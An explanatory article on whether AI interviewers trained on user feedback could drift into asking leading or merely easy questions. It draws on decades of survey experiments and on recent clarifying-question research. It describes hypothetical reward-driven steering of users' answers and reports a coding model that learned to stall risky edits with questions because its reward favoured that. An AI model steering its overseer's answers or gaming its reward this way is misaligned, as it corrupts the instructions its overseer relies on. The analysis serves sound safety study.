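# Could AI interviewers trained on user feedback learn to ask leading questions?

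## What it means for an AI system to interview its user

An AI interviewer is an AI system that questions a person to find out what they want before it, or another system, acts. Coding agents do this before they write a program, and research assistants do it before they compile a report. Some developers now train such systems by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's behaviour to raise a numerical score. In some cases, the score depends on how the person responds to the questions. Pollsters have long known that people's answers change with the wording and order of the questions and the effort needed to answer them. A system scored on people's responses might therefore learn to ask questions that suggest an answer, or to ask only questions that people find easy.

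### One question about payment, asked three ways

Suppose a pottery shop owner asks an assistant for a website and doesn't mention payment. The assistant could ask, "How do you want customers to pay?" It could offer a list to tick: card, bank transfer, cash on collection, don't care. Or it could offer the same list with the first option marked "card (recommended)".

The open question takes the owner the most effort, because they have to remember that half their customers are neighbours who drop in and pay cash. Either list takes a tap or two. But some owners who would have ticked cash on the plain list will tick only card on the other one, because they reasonably assume that the assistant knows more about websites than they do.

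That makes the third version a leading question, which is a question whose wording, presuppositions, options or defaults make one answer more likely regardless of the person's own view. A question can also lead without recommending anything. It can presuppose an answer, as in "Since most of your customers will pay by card, which card provider do you prefer?", or offer a list of payment methods that leaves out cash. Courts restrict leading questions when lawyers examine their own witnesses, to stop the lawyers from coaching the testimony. *SparkMe* (2026), a paper on an AI system for research interviews, counts a question as leading if it steers the reply by adding new content, embedding a presupposition or implicitly evaluating an answer. By that stricter test, even the plain list is slightly leading, because it includes bank transfers, which the owner never mentioned.

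An easy-to-answer question is one that the interviewer chooses or shapes because it takes the person little effort to answer, whether or not the answer is informative. The shop's owner has never thought about who pays when a pot arrives broken, though that may matter more to the shop than anything about card payments. An interviewer that favours easy questions will ask about payment, colours and the logo but never reach breakages, so the website will be wrong even if every answer it collects is accurate.

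A leading question changes the answer, while a preference for easy questions changes which questions the interviewer asks. The recommended list can do both. The plain list is easy to answer and doesn't lead much, as long as its options cover what owners want. The two faults need different checks, because a reader can spot a loaded phrase in a transcript but can't tell from it that the interviewer skipped the question about broken pots.

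Easy questions have an advantage, because a user who gives up on the first open question tells the assistant nothing. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a vague request into a detailed plan through short multiple-choice questions. The paper contrasts closed questions, which are "easy to answer", with open or technical ones that are too hard for non-experts.

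### Developers already use the third form

AI assistants used to ask too few questions. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, observed that language models often responded to an ambiguous request by assuming one interpretation. They suspected that the training data caused this, because people who compare single replies tend to prefer a complete answer over a clarifying question, even when the answer guesses at what the user meant.

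Developers have since pushed the other way. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) asked models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* describes a tool that lets a coding agent pause its research to ask the user targeted questions. Anthropic's *Seeing like an agent* (2026) explains that the company gave its coding agent, Claude Code, a similar tool because answering questions in plain text seemed to take people longer than necessary. The agent stops work until the user replies. According to Anthropic's documentation, the model writes both the questions and the answer options, up to four questions at a time with two to four options each, and developers who build on the tool can let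 users type their own answers.

A planning prompt for OpenAI's coding agent Codex separates facts that the model can look up from preferences that only the user can supply. When the model asks about a preference, it must offer two to four options and recommend a default that fits the user's apparent goals. If the user skips the question, the model proceeds with the recommended option and records it as an assumption. One sample question, about which priority should guide the work, marks "Ship fast" as recommended.

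Recommending a database can be expert help, but it is harder to defend recommending an answer about whether speed matters more to the user than durability, because the user is the expert on that. The user can at least see the default and can object later to the written assumption.

### The person answering is also the overseer

An overseer is the person whose answers direct or approve the AI system's work. With an AI interviewer, this is often a non-expert user who delegated the job partly because they could not do it or check it themselves. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how the company Cursor trains its coding model Composer. It describes the user as the person who "oversees and directs" what the model does.

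The overseer's answers remain in use after the interview. Zhou and colleagues put them into a product requirements document, a written statement of what the website must do, and a coding agent builds the site from it. Zhou and colleagues also suggest that the interviewer could then check the code against the document on the user's behalf.

Suppose the pottery owner ticked "card (recommended)" and nothing else. The document then lists only card payment. The coding agent builds a site that takes cards, a tester compares the site with the document, and the site passes. If the document had listed cash and the agent had left it out, the same test would have caught the error. The test can't catch a distorted answer, because the site and the document are both based on that answer.

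The owner might still notice on seeing the finished site, but that safeguard may be weaker than it looks. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that people who answer clarifying questions then spend less time reviewing the result. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that accumulated preferences may amplify an early misunderstanding until the system gets stuck on the wrong objective.

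The document should capture the owner's intent, which is what they want from the task, including what they have not said. In ordinary use nobody has a written copy of that intent, so researchers write it down first. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from a full description of a picture, breaks it into separate details, hides some of them, and gives the interviewer a short request built from the rest. The recovered intent is the share of hidden details that appear in the interviewer's final description, so an interviewer that recovers three out of four scores 0.75.

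### How training changes the questions

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's policy, the learned rule that determines its next question or action. In a language model, the policy assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training changes the policy to increase a number called the reward.

1. The policy conducts several conversations that start from the same request. It picks its words partly at random, so one conversation may cover cash and another fonts.
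2. A scoring rule assigns each conversation a reward.
3. The training program compares each reward with the average for that request.
4. The program adjusts the model so that the words in above-average conversations become likelier and the words in below-average ones less likely. The next cycle starts from the altered policy.

Pranav M R and colleagues use 32 conversations per request and eight requests per update. In a smaller example, four conversations receive rewards of 0.75, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.25. The average is 0.50, so the first conversation gets +0.25, the last gets −0.25, and the middle two get zero and don't push the policy either way. The program applies each conversation's figure to every word the model produced in it, including its reasoning, without tracking which question led to the reward.

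The questions an AI interviewer learns to ask depend on what its reward measures. User feedback means signals from the user, such as ratings, acceptances or non-answers, that a developer uses as reward. A non-answer is a reply such as "don't know" or "don't care" that gives no preference.

The clearest worked example comes from a product that suggests code and asks no questions. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a simplified reward of 0.75 when a programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the programmer rejects it, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.25. A policy that maximises this reward will show a suggestion whenever *p* is above 0.25. The real reward also depends on factors such as the size of the suggestion, but the simplified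 reward is the same whether the programmer accepts a suggestion in haste or after reading it carefully.

Recovered intent, by contrast, is scored by comparing the result with a hidden specification, so the score doesn't depend on whether the person liked the question.

### Why simulated users stand in for people

Training requires many conversations. Pranav M R and colleagues set theirs to run for up to 300 updates, each using eight requests with 32 conversations per request. That allows for as many as 76,800 conversations, some with 15 questions. Hardly anyone would pay people to take part in that many, so researchers use a simulated user, a language model that plays the person answering during training or testing.

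Researchers usually give the simulated user the full intent but restrict what it may reveal. In the picture task, it must answer only what the interviewer asks. One variant also simulates limited patience and eventually stops answering. In an earlier form of the idea, Zhang and colleagues simulated one user for each plausible reading of an ambiguous query and ranked clarifying questions by how many of those users ended up with the answer they expected. Simulated users can also supply user feedback. For example, a language model produces the non-answers that Zhou and colleagues count during training.

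Cursor trains Composer on live users and can release a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson and colleagues say it uses live users because the person is the hardest part of the setting to simulate. This difficulty is serious for leading questions, because a simulated user might react to them differently from a real one. If it reads its answers off a specification, it might ignore the word "recommended" where a shop owner would defer to it, or it might be more compliant than the shop owner.

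### Drift without any intention to manipulate

A policy can learn to ask leading questions without anything resembling a plan. Suppose the reward falls by 1 for each "don't care" reply, regardless of the owner's actual view of cash. If three owners in ten give that reply to the plain payment list and one in ten gives it to the recommended list, the plain list earns −0.3 on average and the recommended list −0.1. Conversations with the recommended list therefore score above average more often, so each round of updates makes that wording slightly more likely. After enough rounds, the policy may use it almost every time.

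The same calculation would favour the payment question over the one about broken pots if people shrug more often when asked about breakages. These figures are invented, and only measurement can show whether real wordings differ in this way.

Cursor has reported a related, unplanned change in its model Composer. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits to a user's code, so it could be penalized for a bad edit but not for asking a clarifying question. Jackson and colleagues write that the model began to put off risky edits by asking questions. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if staff had not caught the change through monitoring and altered the reward. This brief account gives no evidence about how the model worded its questions, but it does show that a reward can have an unintended effect on when a model asks them.

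### Three views of the risk

One view is that user feedback teaches leading questions, because suggesting an answer is often an easier way to get a good response than finding out what the person wants. On this view, the danger grows with training, because a system that searches more thoroughly for reward will find more wordings that people go along with.

A second view is that the problem lies in the choice of reward. If the interviewer is rewarded for correctly recovering the user's intent, a question that draws out a false answer lowers its score, so training should make it better at asking questions.

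On the third view, there is not always a true answer for the question to distort, because people form many of their preferences when asked about them. The owner may have had no opinion on refunds until the list appeared. In that case, the useful task is to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

The first two views disagree about what a given reward encourages and whether any practical reward can distinguish a true answer from a convenient one. They also disagree about whether interviewers, including human ones, drift towards easy questions when easy interviews are rewarded, and whether people and simulated users follow an AI interviewer's lead equally readily, or at all. The third view matters most for detection, because a test that compares answers with a person's real preference assumes that the person had one. As of December 2026, no known study has counted leading questions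 before and after training on user feedback, so much of the evidence on these points is drawn by analogy from related cases.

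## How wording, order and effort change survey answers

Surveys supply the oldest and largest body of evidence on leading questions. Since the 1940s, researchers have run split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly give people different versions of a question and compare the answers. Random assignment means the groups should hold similar views, so a large gap between their answers must come from the question. Developers could test an AI interviewer in the same way.

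The method shows that a question changed the answers, but it rarely shows which version came closer to what people thought. An opinion poll, unlike the picture task of Pranav M R and colleagues, has no hidden specification to check the answers against.

### Four steps from question to answer

Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski divided answering a survey question into four steps in *The Psychology of Survey Response* (2000). Suppose an assistant asks the pottery shop owner, "How do your customers usually pay?"

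1. The owner has to understand the question, which includes deciding whether "customers" covers the gallery that orders forty mugs every Christmas. Wording matters here, and so do the answer options. A list of cards and bank transfers suggests that the assistant means online sales only.
2. The owner recalls some relevant facts, though never all of them. If the previous question was about web orders, web customers will come to mind before the neighbours who pay cash.
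3. The owner turns those memories into a judgement. An argument inside the question can tip it, and so can a comparison with whatever the assistant asked a moment earlier.
4. The owner reports the judgement in a form that the assistant accepts. Somebody who thinks "mostly cash, except in December" still has to tick a box.

People don't always go through all four steps. A tired owner can skip recall and judgement and tick the first box that looks acceptable, so the design of the question has more influence on the answer.

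### Wording

In an experiment published in 1941, Donald Rugg asked some Americans whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and asked others whether it should forbid them. Answering no to the first question means the same as answering yes to the second, but 62% would not allow the speeches and only 46% would forbid them, as Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) recount in *Investigating variation in replicability*.

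Rugg's explanation, quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*, was that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent, which would mean the word changes what people consider. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, traced the gap to how people report their attitudes. Her experiments indicate that people have similar attitudes when answering both questions but translate them differently into yes and no. Someone mildly uneasy about such speeches might decline both to allow them and to forbid them, because "yes, forbid" sounds harsher than they feel. If Holleman is right, the wording changes the recorded answer without changing the opinion. That would be enough to spoil an interview with the pottery owner, because the coding agent works from the recorded answers.

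Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found the gap again in the 1970s, as did Klein and colleagues when they reran the question in 36 samples. However, *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) summarises a meta-analysis by Holleman in which the size of the effect varied greatly between studies. The average effect was large, but in some studies it ran the other way.

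Mentioning a reason in a question can also change people's answers. In January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, Pew Research Center (2003) asked 611 Americans whether they favoured military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule, and 68% did. When it asked another 607 the same question with the words "even if it meant that U.S. forces might suffer thousands of casualties", 43% did. In a *Los Angeles Times* poll from the previous month, support fell similarly, from 58% to 42%, once the interviewer mentioned casualties.

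Either of Pew's versions could be seen as the leading one. The longer version mentions a drawback that some people might not have thought of, while the shorter one mentions only what the war was meant to achieve. An assistant that asks "Would you like customer accounts, so that people can track their orders?" makes the same mistake as the shorter version, giving a benefit but no drawback. Few people would notice this in a transcript, because nothing in the question is false or loaded.

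Describing the same act differently can change how many people support it. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* (2021) reports that 51% of respondents in 2005 favoured letting doctors "give terminally ill patients the means to end their lives", while 44% favoured letting them "assist terminally ill patients in committing suicide".

The list of answers matters as much as the question. After the 2008 presidential election, Pew asked voters which issue had mattered most to them. The economy was named by 35% of those who answered in their own words and chosen by 58% of those who heard a list of five issues. People who heard the list could name something else, but only 8% did. Among those who answered in their own words, 43% named an issue that was not on the list. Several of the coding tools described earlier let users type their own answer beside the suggested ones. Pew's result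 is a reason to doubt that this option corrects a bad list, although a voter on the telephone is in a different position from an owner planning a website.

Answers also depend on how broadly an option is defined. In January 2002, 34% of respondents told Pew that President Bush should focus on foreign policy rather than domestic policy. When the option was "the war on terrorism" instead of "foreign policy", 52% chose it.

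Numbers in the options can serve as hints. In a 1985 experiment, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. One scale ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", and the other started at "up to two and a half hours" and went up. Fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours on the low scale, where that answer looked extreme. Respondents seem to read the middle of a scale as normal and place themselves accordingly. When Klein and colleagues repeated the experiment, the effect was clear in their pooled data and statistically significant in two thirds of the individual samples. They also found that a misleading figure placed before a question about a quantity, such as the population of Chicago, pulled estimates towards it in all 36 samples. An assistant that offers three budget ranges is giving hints of this kind,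 whether or not the ranges suit the shop.

In 1974, Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer tested a different kind of wording, in which a word takes a fact for granted. They showed 45 students short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted" each other, using different verbs for different students. The average estimate was about 41 miles an hour with "smashed" and about 32 with "contacted".

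That difference could arise when students report a speed, even if their memories are the same. A student wavering between 30 and 40 might take the verb as a clue and say 40. To test for a change in memory, Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment with 150 students and a single film. They asked a third of the students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, asked another third the same question with "hit", and didn't ask the rest about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 in the "hit" group and 6 in the group not asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer concluded that the verb had become part of the memory, but a student who remembered only the word "smashed" could have inferred the glass from it. Still, the result shows that a presupposition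 in one question can affect answers to a different question days later. Unlike in most opinion polls, the experimenters also knew the right answer. But the groups were small and included only students, and an AI interviewer asks more often about wishes than about witnessed events.

### Order

In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should admit Communist news reporters and let them send reports home. When people were asked this question on its own, 37% said yes, compared with 73% of those who had first answered whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters, according to Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*.

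The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. People who have just demanded access for American reporters find it awkward to refuse the same to the other side. Stark and colleagues argue that this can happen only if people accept the norm, feel differently about the two sides, and do not think of the norm until the second question prompts them to. They tested the idea with an old pair of questions about whether businesses and labour unions should be allowed to give money to political campaigns. In 1947, support for business contributions was 14% when that question came first and 24% when it followed the one about unions. Support for union contributions was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it followed the one about businesses.

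Between 2013 and 2015 Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment in the United States and nine other countries. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and Britain, where people favoured one group over the other in the expected way, asking about unions first raised support for business contributions by roughly four to six points. The matching fall in support for union contributions appeared only in the United States and Canada. In Germany, Norway and Sweden, where opinions of the two groups differed too little to produce the effect, question order made no significant difference.

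Their other experiment fit its theory less well. Schuman and Presser had found that support for legal abortion when a married woman wants no more children was 12.6 points lower if people were first asked about a case of serious birth defect. One explanation is contrast, where a reason looks weaker just after a stronger one. This should happen only where people consider a birth defect a much stronger reason. But Stark and colleagues found drops of about ten points in Denmark and Norway, which did not meet that condition. The effect does appear in different countries, but nobody is sure why, and a developer would have trouble predicting from theory which pairs of questions will affect each other's answers.

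Question order can make people's answers more different or more alike. In December 2008, 88% of Pew respondents who had just rated President Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. A month earlier, 81% of those first asked about Democrats working with Republicans said Republican leaders should work with Barack Obama, compared with 66% of those not asked that question first. The effect may also be stronger in one direction. Devin Burns and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies, ran two new experiments, and found that negative items affected the positive items after them more than positive items affected the negative items after them.

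People who have just answered a set of closed questions are much more likely to repeat the ideas in them when they are then asked an open question, so Pew puts open questions about national problems near the start of its surveys. An assistant that begins with tick lists about payment, colours and the logo and ends with "Is there anything else?" asks in the wrong order, because the owner will probably think of more things similar to those already listed.

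The order of options within a question also affects answers. In telephone surveys people tend to choose options they hear late in the list, because they remember the last one best. On paper or a screen they tend to choose options near the top, because they can stop reading at the first acceptable answer. On the pottery owner's marked list, "card" was both at the top and marked "recommended", so a high rate of card answers could be due to the position, the word or both.

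Pew shuffles many of its lists so that no option benefits overall from its position. Pew acknowledges that this spreads the bias evenly rather than removing it. That is acceptable to pollsters because they want an average over a thousand people. But the pottery owner sees the list in only one order, and the assistant builds a website from that single answer.

### Effort

Jon Krosnick's account of survey error starts from the observation that answering a question well takes effort. People who satisfice give an acceptable answer with little thought instead of working out an accurate one. In *Satisficing*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) used data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans, to examine whether people do this when answering well is demanding.

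Krosnick developed the theory in 1991. A person may go through recall and judgement carelessly, or may skip both and simply look for something reasonable to say. He named several habits that result: choosing the first plausible option, agreeing with whatever the question asserts, favouring the status quo, giving every item in a list the same rating, and replying "don't know". Three conditions govern how likely this is. It becomes likelier as the question gets harder, and less likely as the person's ability and motivation rise. Krosnick wrote the relation roughly as

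likelihood of satisficing ∝ difficulty ÷ (ability × motivation)

Nobody measures the three quantities precisely enough to calculate with the formula, but it shows how ability and motivation combine. Because they multiply, a keen respondent can make up for limited knowledge, and an expert who has lost interest may do no better than a novice. A non-expert overseer answering the twelfth question about a website is at a disadvantage on all three quantities, unless they care a good deal about the outcome. An owner often does, unlike someone whom a pollster interrupts at dinner.

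The theory also links effort to leading questions. Krosnick, Narayan and Smith proposed that cues in the questions direct people's shortcuts. Someone who isn't going to work out an answer will use the easiest one available, which may be the first in the list, the one the question asserts or the one with a label. A weak cue is therefore more likely to affect answers to a hard question. If that is right, people will often accept the defaults when an interviewer asks hard questions and supplies a default answer with each.

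Acquiescence is the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Schuman and Presser told one group of Americans that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about six in ten agreed. Nearly six in ten of another group agreed that social conditions are more to blame than individuals. Pew notes that people with less education and less information agree more often, and that the tendency is stronger when an interviewer is present. It recommends offering a choice between two statements. By that advice, "Should the site feel traditional or modern?" is a better question than "The site should feel modern, shouldn't it?"

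The research on acquiescence is less consistent than that advice suggests. In the forbid/allow experiments, people said no too often to both versions. Kamoen and colleagues review studies of other word pairs in which people mostly said yes too often, though not on every item; in one study, seven of twelve statements showed this bias. In their own twelve experiments on how readers rate texts, the bias was again towards no. For five of thirteen word pairs, people were more likely to reject the negative description than to accept the positive one. For example, they were more likely to deny that a text was impersonal than to call it personal. If people simply like agreeing, adding an explicit "or oppose" to a question should help, but it made little difference in Schuman and Presser's work.

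Response burden is the time and mental effort that answering demands. In 1978, Norman Bradburn identified four sources of it: the length of the interview, the effort each answer takes, the stress the questions cause, and how often the person is interviewed. He also argued that burden depends partly on how people see the task. Half an hour on something they care about can feel like less of a burden than five minutes on something that seems pointless. Explaining why the assistant needs to know about broken pots might therefore reduce the burden as much as shortening the interview would.

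Burden is what an interview requires of a person, and satisficing is one possible response to it. The person may also give up, or pay closer attention because the subject has become interesting. Pew recommends opening with simple, engaging questions and not placing several difficult ones in a row. This advice is about where to place hard questions and doesn't justify dropping them, although human interviewers who benefit from quick interviews may be tempted to do so.

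An easier format does not always give better answers. Pew found in 2019 that people tended to answer more accurately, especially on sensitive subjects, when they chose an answer for each item separately than when they were asked to tick all that apply. Ticking items on a list takes less effort, but an unticked box is ambiguous because the respondent may have rejected the item or may never have read that far.

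### Offering people a way not to answer

A survey can leave "no opinion" off its list of answers, include it with the other options, or first ask whether the person has a view at all. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, explicitly offering the option typically raised the share of people who chose it by about 20 percentage points. Those people would otherwise have picked a side. The balance between the two sides often stayed about the same without them, but not always.

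HuffPost's *Contradictory Iran Polls Show Why It Matters How You Ask* describes how several pollsters asked Americans about the nuclear agreement with Iran and got conflicting results. Only YouGov explicitly offered an "unsure" option, and 26% chose it. HuffPost suggests that people with little information may fall back on party loyalty. In the Pew survey, whose question gave the least information about the deal, Republicans were 41 points more likely than Democrats to disapprove.

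In a 1980 study, George Bishop and colleagues asked people in the Cincinnati area whether the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which did not exist, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion when the question did not offer "no opinion" as an answer. The share fell steeply when interviewers first asked whether people had thought about the matter. The answers need not have been random, since people can guess from the name what such a law would do and answer from their general feelings about government. But to an analyst, the results would have looked like public disagreement over a real law.

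An AI interviewer can run into the same problem. If it asks a shop owner whether the site should use server-side rendering and offers only yes and no buttons, the owner will pick one, even without an opinion. The requirements document will then list that answer as a preference, with nothing to distinguish it from the owner's firm wish to accept cash.

In 2002, Krosnick and twelve co-authors challenged the conclusion, suggested by this evidence, that an interviewer should always offer a "don't know" option. If some people choose "no opinion" to avoid thinking, offering it will lose real opinions as well as invented ones. They used nine experiments in three household surveys to test whether people use the option this way. "No opinion" answers were most common among people with less education, among people who had put little effort into answering, on questions late in the survey, and when people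 answered secretly instead of aloud. These are roughly the conditions in which the theory of satisficing predicts that people will take the most shortcuts.

Krosnick and his co-authors also looked at the quality of the answers, and found no loss of consistency from one occasion to the next when the "no opinion" option was removed. If the people who choose that option really have no opinion, removing it should force them to make one up, and their answers should become less consistent. The researchers concluded that offering the option may prevent surveys from measuring some meaningful opinions.

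The two findings are compatible, because Bishop chose a subject on which nobody could have had a real opinion, while Krosnick and his co-authors used ordinary survey topics. An interview about a website contains both sorts of question. The owner has no view on rendering, but probably has one on who should pay for a broken pot and needs a minute to work it out. "Don't care" is therefore the right answer about rendering, but about breakages it may only mean that the owner wants to finish. Zhou and colleagues count such replies during training without distinguishing the two cases. A follow-up question could often tell them apart, but it would take more effort from the owner.

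### How far the findings carry

Psychologists have had to retract many famous results or lower their estimates of the effects, but survey experiments have replicated better than most. Klein and colleagues tested thirteen effects on 6,344 people and found consistent support for ten. The failures included two supposed effects on political attitudes, one from glimpsing a flag and one from glimpsing banknotes. The effects of wording and order held up in the pooled samples.

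Pooling the samples mattered, however, because the reporter question, with North Korea or another suitable country in place of the Communist bloc, produced a statistically significant effect in only 36% of them individually. Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, point out that the differences between samples were no larger than chance would produce, so the effect was probably present in all of them but undetectable in the smaller ones, many of which had about a hundred people. The effect does seem to have weakened over time, and Schuman and Presser had already found a much smaller gap in 1980 than the one from 1948. If a developer compares two wordings on fifty users and sees no difference, that is very weak evidence that the wording has no effect.

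In Silber and colleagues' own experiment, the effect of wording did vary between countries. In 1974, 65.8% of Americans thought that a person should be "allowed to speak" in their community against churches and religion, compared with 71.7% when the wording was "allowed the freedom to speak". Four decades later the difference reappeared in the United States, Canada, Germany, Taiwan and the Netherlands, but not in the other six countries in the study. Silber and colleagues found it only where people prize freedom especially highly. A loaded word sways people who care about what it evokes, so a list of suspect phrases compiled from American users may miss what sways people elsewhere.

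In a well-known 1991 study, Schwarz and colleagues reported that people who had to recall twelve occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who had to recall six, apparently because they took the difficulty of finding twelve as evidence that they weren't assertive. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021) describes a project that repeated twelve experiments on a large national sample, and this was the only one that failed to replicate. A meta-analysis of many small studies still found a moderate effect after correcting for unpublished failures. The large sample deserves more weight, so the idea that a hard question changes people's opinion of themselves is too doubtful to rely on, but satisficing doesn't depend on that idea.

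When Krosnick and Schuman compared people with strong and weak attitudes in 1988, those who called an issue important, or felt certain about it, were mostly no less affected by the form of the question. The main exception was the middle option, which drew people with weaker views. The overall result seems at odds with Roberts (2017), which lists resistance to change among the usual marks of a strong attitude. If Holleman is right about the reporting step, this may be because even a firm attitude has to be expressed as a yes or a no. Education gives no clear protection either. Some earlier studies found stronger order effects among people with less schooling, but Stark and colleagues, with far more respondents, found no such difference.

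Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, found that combining several items into one score did not adequately solve the problem of wording. If the questions are all biased in the same direction, the combined score will be too, and an AI interviewer that has settled on one style of asking will tend to produce such questions.

The table lists each effect, the feature of a question that produces it, and a form it could take in the pottery owner's interview.

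| Effect | Feature of the question | Possible form in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid/allow gap | A verb that makes "yes" sound extreme | "Should the site forbid returns?" |
| Added argument | A cost or benefit given without its counterpart | "Do you want card payment, even with the fees?" |
| Presupposition | A word that takes a fact for granted | "How much do slow deliveries annoy your buyers?" |
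| Closed list | Options that name some answers and omit others | Card or bank transfer, with no mention of cash |
| Scale range | Numbers that hint at what is normal | Budget ranges that start at $5,000 |
| Question order | An earlier question that sets a comparison or a standard of fairness | Refunds for broken pots, straight after refunds for late parcels |
| Option order | First place on a screen, or last place when read aloud | "Card" at the top of every list |
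| Acquiescence | A statement to accept or reject | "The site should look modern. Agree?" |
| Satisficing | A hard question with an acceptable answer in view | A technical choice with a default already marked |
| Invented opinion | A demand for a view with no way to decline | Yes or no on server-side rendering |
| Hidden opinion | An easy exit from a question that needs thought | "Don't care" beside a question about breakages |

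## An AI interviewer trained on its user's replies

Pollsters can rewrite their own questions if they notice that they're leading. In a February 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to adjust an AI interviewer's questions, and in one version of the training the only reward came from the user's replies. The study later appeared at the ICML machine-learning conference as *Steering LLMs to Assist Humans via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. The researchers wanted to help people without technical knowledge direct an AI system that knows far more than they do about building websites. They weren't studying leading questions, but they describe in detail how they trained and tested the interviewer, and they published some of its conversations.

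### From a request to a tree of decisions

The system starts from a short request, such as one for a Spanish-language news site aimed mainly at readers in Peru. A language model turns the request into an interview plan structured as a tree. The first branches are the five parts of a product requirements document: an overview, the core functions, "non-functional" requirements such as speed and security, the user experience, and the business rules. Each branch divides into smaller topics, called nodes. For the news site, the overview divided into positioning, market analysis and business model.

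The interviewer takes the first open node and discusses only that topic. Zhou and colleagues instruct it to use multiple-choice and ranking questions. For the news site, it described three kinds of reader and asked which mattered most. The user ranked professionals who follow current affairs first, general readers second and politically engaged young people last, and rated their confidence in this ranking at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interviewer then asked where the site should invest to attract those professionals. The user chose data-driven journalism over investigations, expert analysis and comparisons between countries, with a confidence of 0.9. After a few more exchanges, the interviewer writes a summary of what the user wants at that node.

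Another model then uses the answers to revise the rest of the plan, and can add, change or delete any topic the interviewer hasn't reached yet. After the exchange about readers and journalism, it deleted market analysis from the plan for the news site. In another case, a user decided that visitors could do everything on the site as long as their uploads carried a mark, and the system added a topic about managing the marks. Once the interviewer has covered every topic, a further model combines the summaries into the requirements document.

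These revisions give early questions more influence than they would have in a fixed questionnaire. A pollster's leading question spoils one answer and perhaps the next few. With these revisions, a leading question can also cause the interviewer to drop a later question that would have exposed the mistake. This is one way the early misunderstandings that Zhou and colleagues warn about could grow. They recommend transparent interaction design as a safeguard and say the method is not meant for safety-critical work.

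### A hidden document as the answer key

The test follows a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a setup in which non-experts try to get reliable work out of a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than an expert. Experts judge the result at the end but give no help before then. In their own experiment, Bowman and colleagues used exam and reading questions with known answers, so they could check the results without experts.

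To measure how well an interviewer learns what someone wants from a website, Zhou and colleagues build each test case from a short request and a full requirements document that the interviewer never sees. A simulated user, told to act as an entrepreneur who can't write code, answers the interviewer's questions from that document. A language model then compares the document the interviewer writes with a list of requirements drawn from the hidden one. Each requirement scores 1 if the interviewer's document mentions it, 0.5 if the description is inadequate, and 0 if it is missing. The average is the alignment score.

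This key can reveal some faults that a pollster would never find. The hidden document for the news site describes the Peruvian newspaper *La República* and presents professional fact-checking as a core competitive advantage. When the interviewer asked where to invest, none of its four options was fact-checking. The user picked data journalism, which is also in the hidden document, and the interviewer's summary then made it the site's core focus. Pew's list of election issues had the same fault, since few people named an issue that wasn't on it. The damage may have been temporary here, because the plan included fact-checking tools under a later topic.

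However, the score doesn't penalise unwanted additions. In one published example, the interviewer offered a user three ways of taking payment, and the user chose Alipay. The final document also listed WeChat Pay, credit cards, Apple Pay and, in some areas, payment after delivery. Zhou and colleagues present this as the system balancing the user's preference with expertise. Their instructions allow the interviewer to skip the user's confirmation when it can identify the best choice.

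Such additions might, by luck, restore cash as a payment option for the pottery shop owner who ticked "card (recommended)". They might also commit the owner to four payment services that nobody asked for. In both cases the document would score well on payment, whether or not the question had elicited the owner's own view. A system that fills in the usual features of a website can therefore hide the effects of a leading question from this score.

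### Results before any training

Zhou and colleagues first tested the method with existing models. They compared it with a free-form interviewer that talked to the same simulated user without the questioning strategy. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the alignment score rose from 0.359 in free-form dialogue to 0.554 with the tree, out of a possible 1. This is the 54% improvement they report in the abstract.

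The closed questions account for only part of the gain. When the researchers kept them but stopped updating the tree, the score on the second part of the document was 4.7% better than in free-form dialogue. When o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, updated the tree, the improvement was 11.7%. Carrying earlier answers forward therefore seems to help at least as much as making each question easy, although it could also spread an early mistake.

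The researchers then had a coding agent, Claude Code, build complete websites from two sets of documents, one produced by the new method and the other by a system that asked no questions. Claude Opus 4.5, which had built the sites, also judged them, and its average score rose from 0.338 without questions to 0.656 with the interview. Human judges' scores rose much less, from 0.453 to 0.520.

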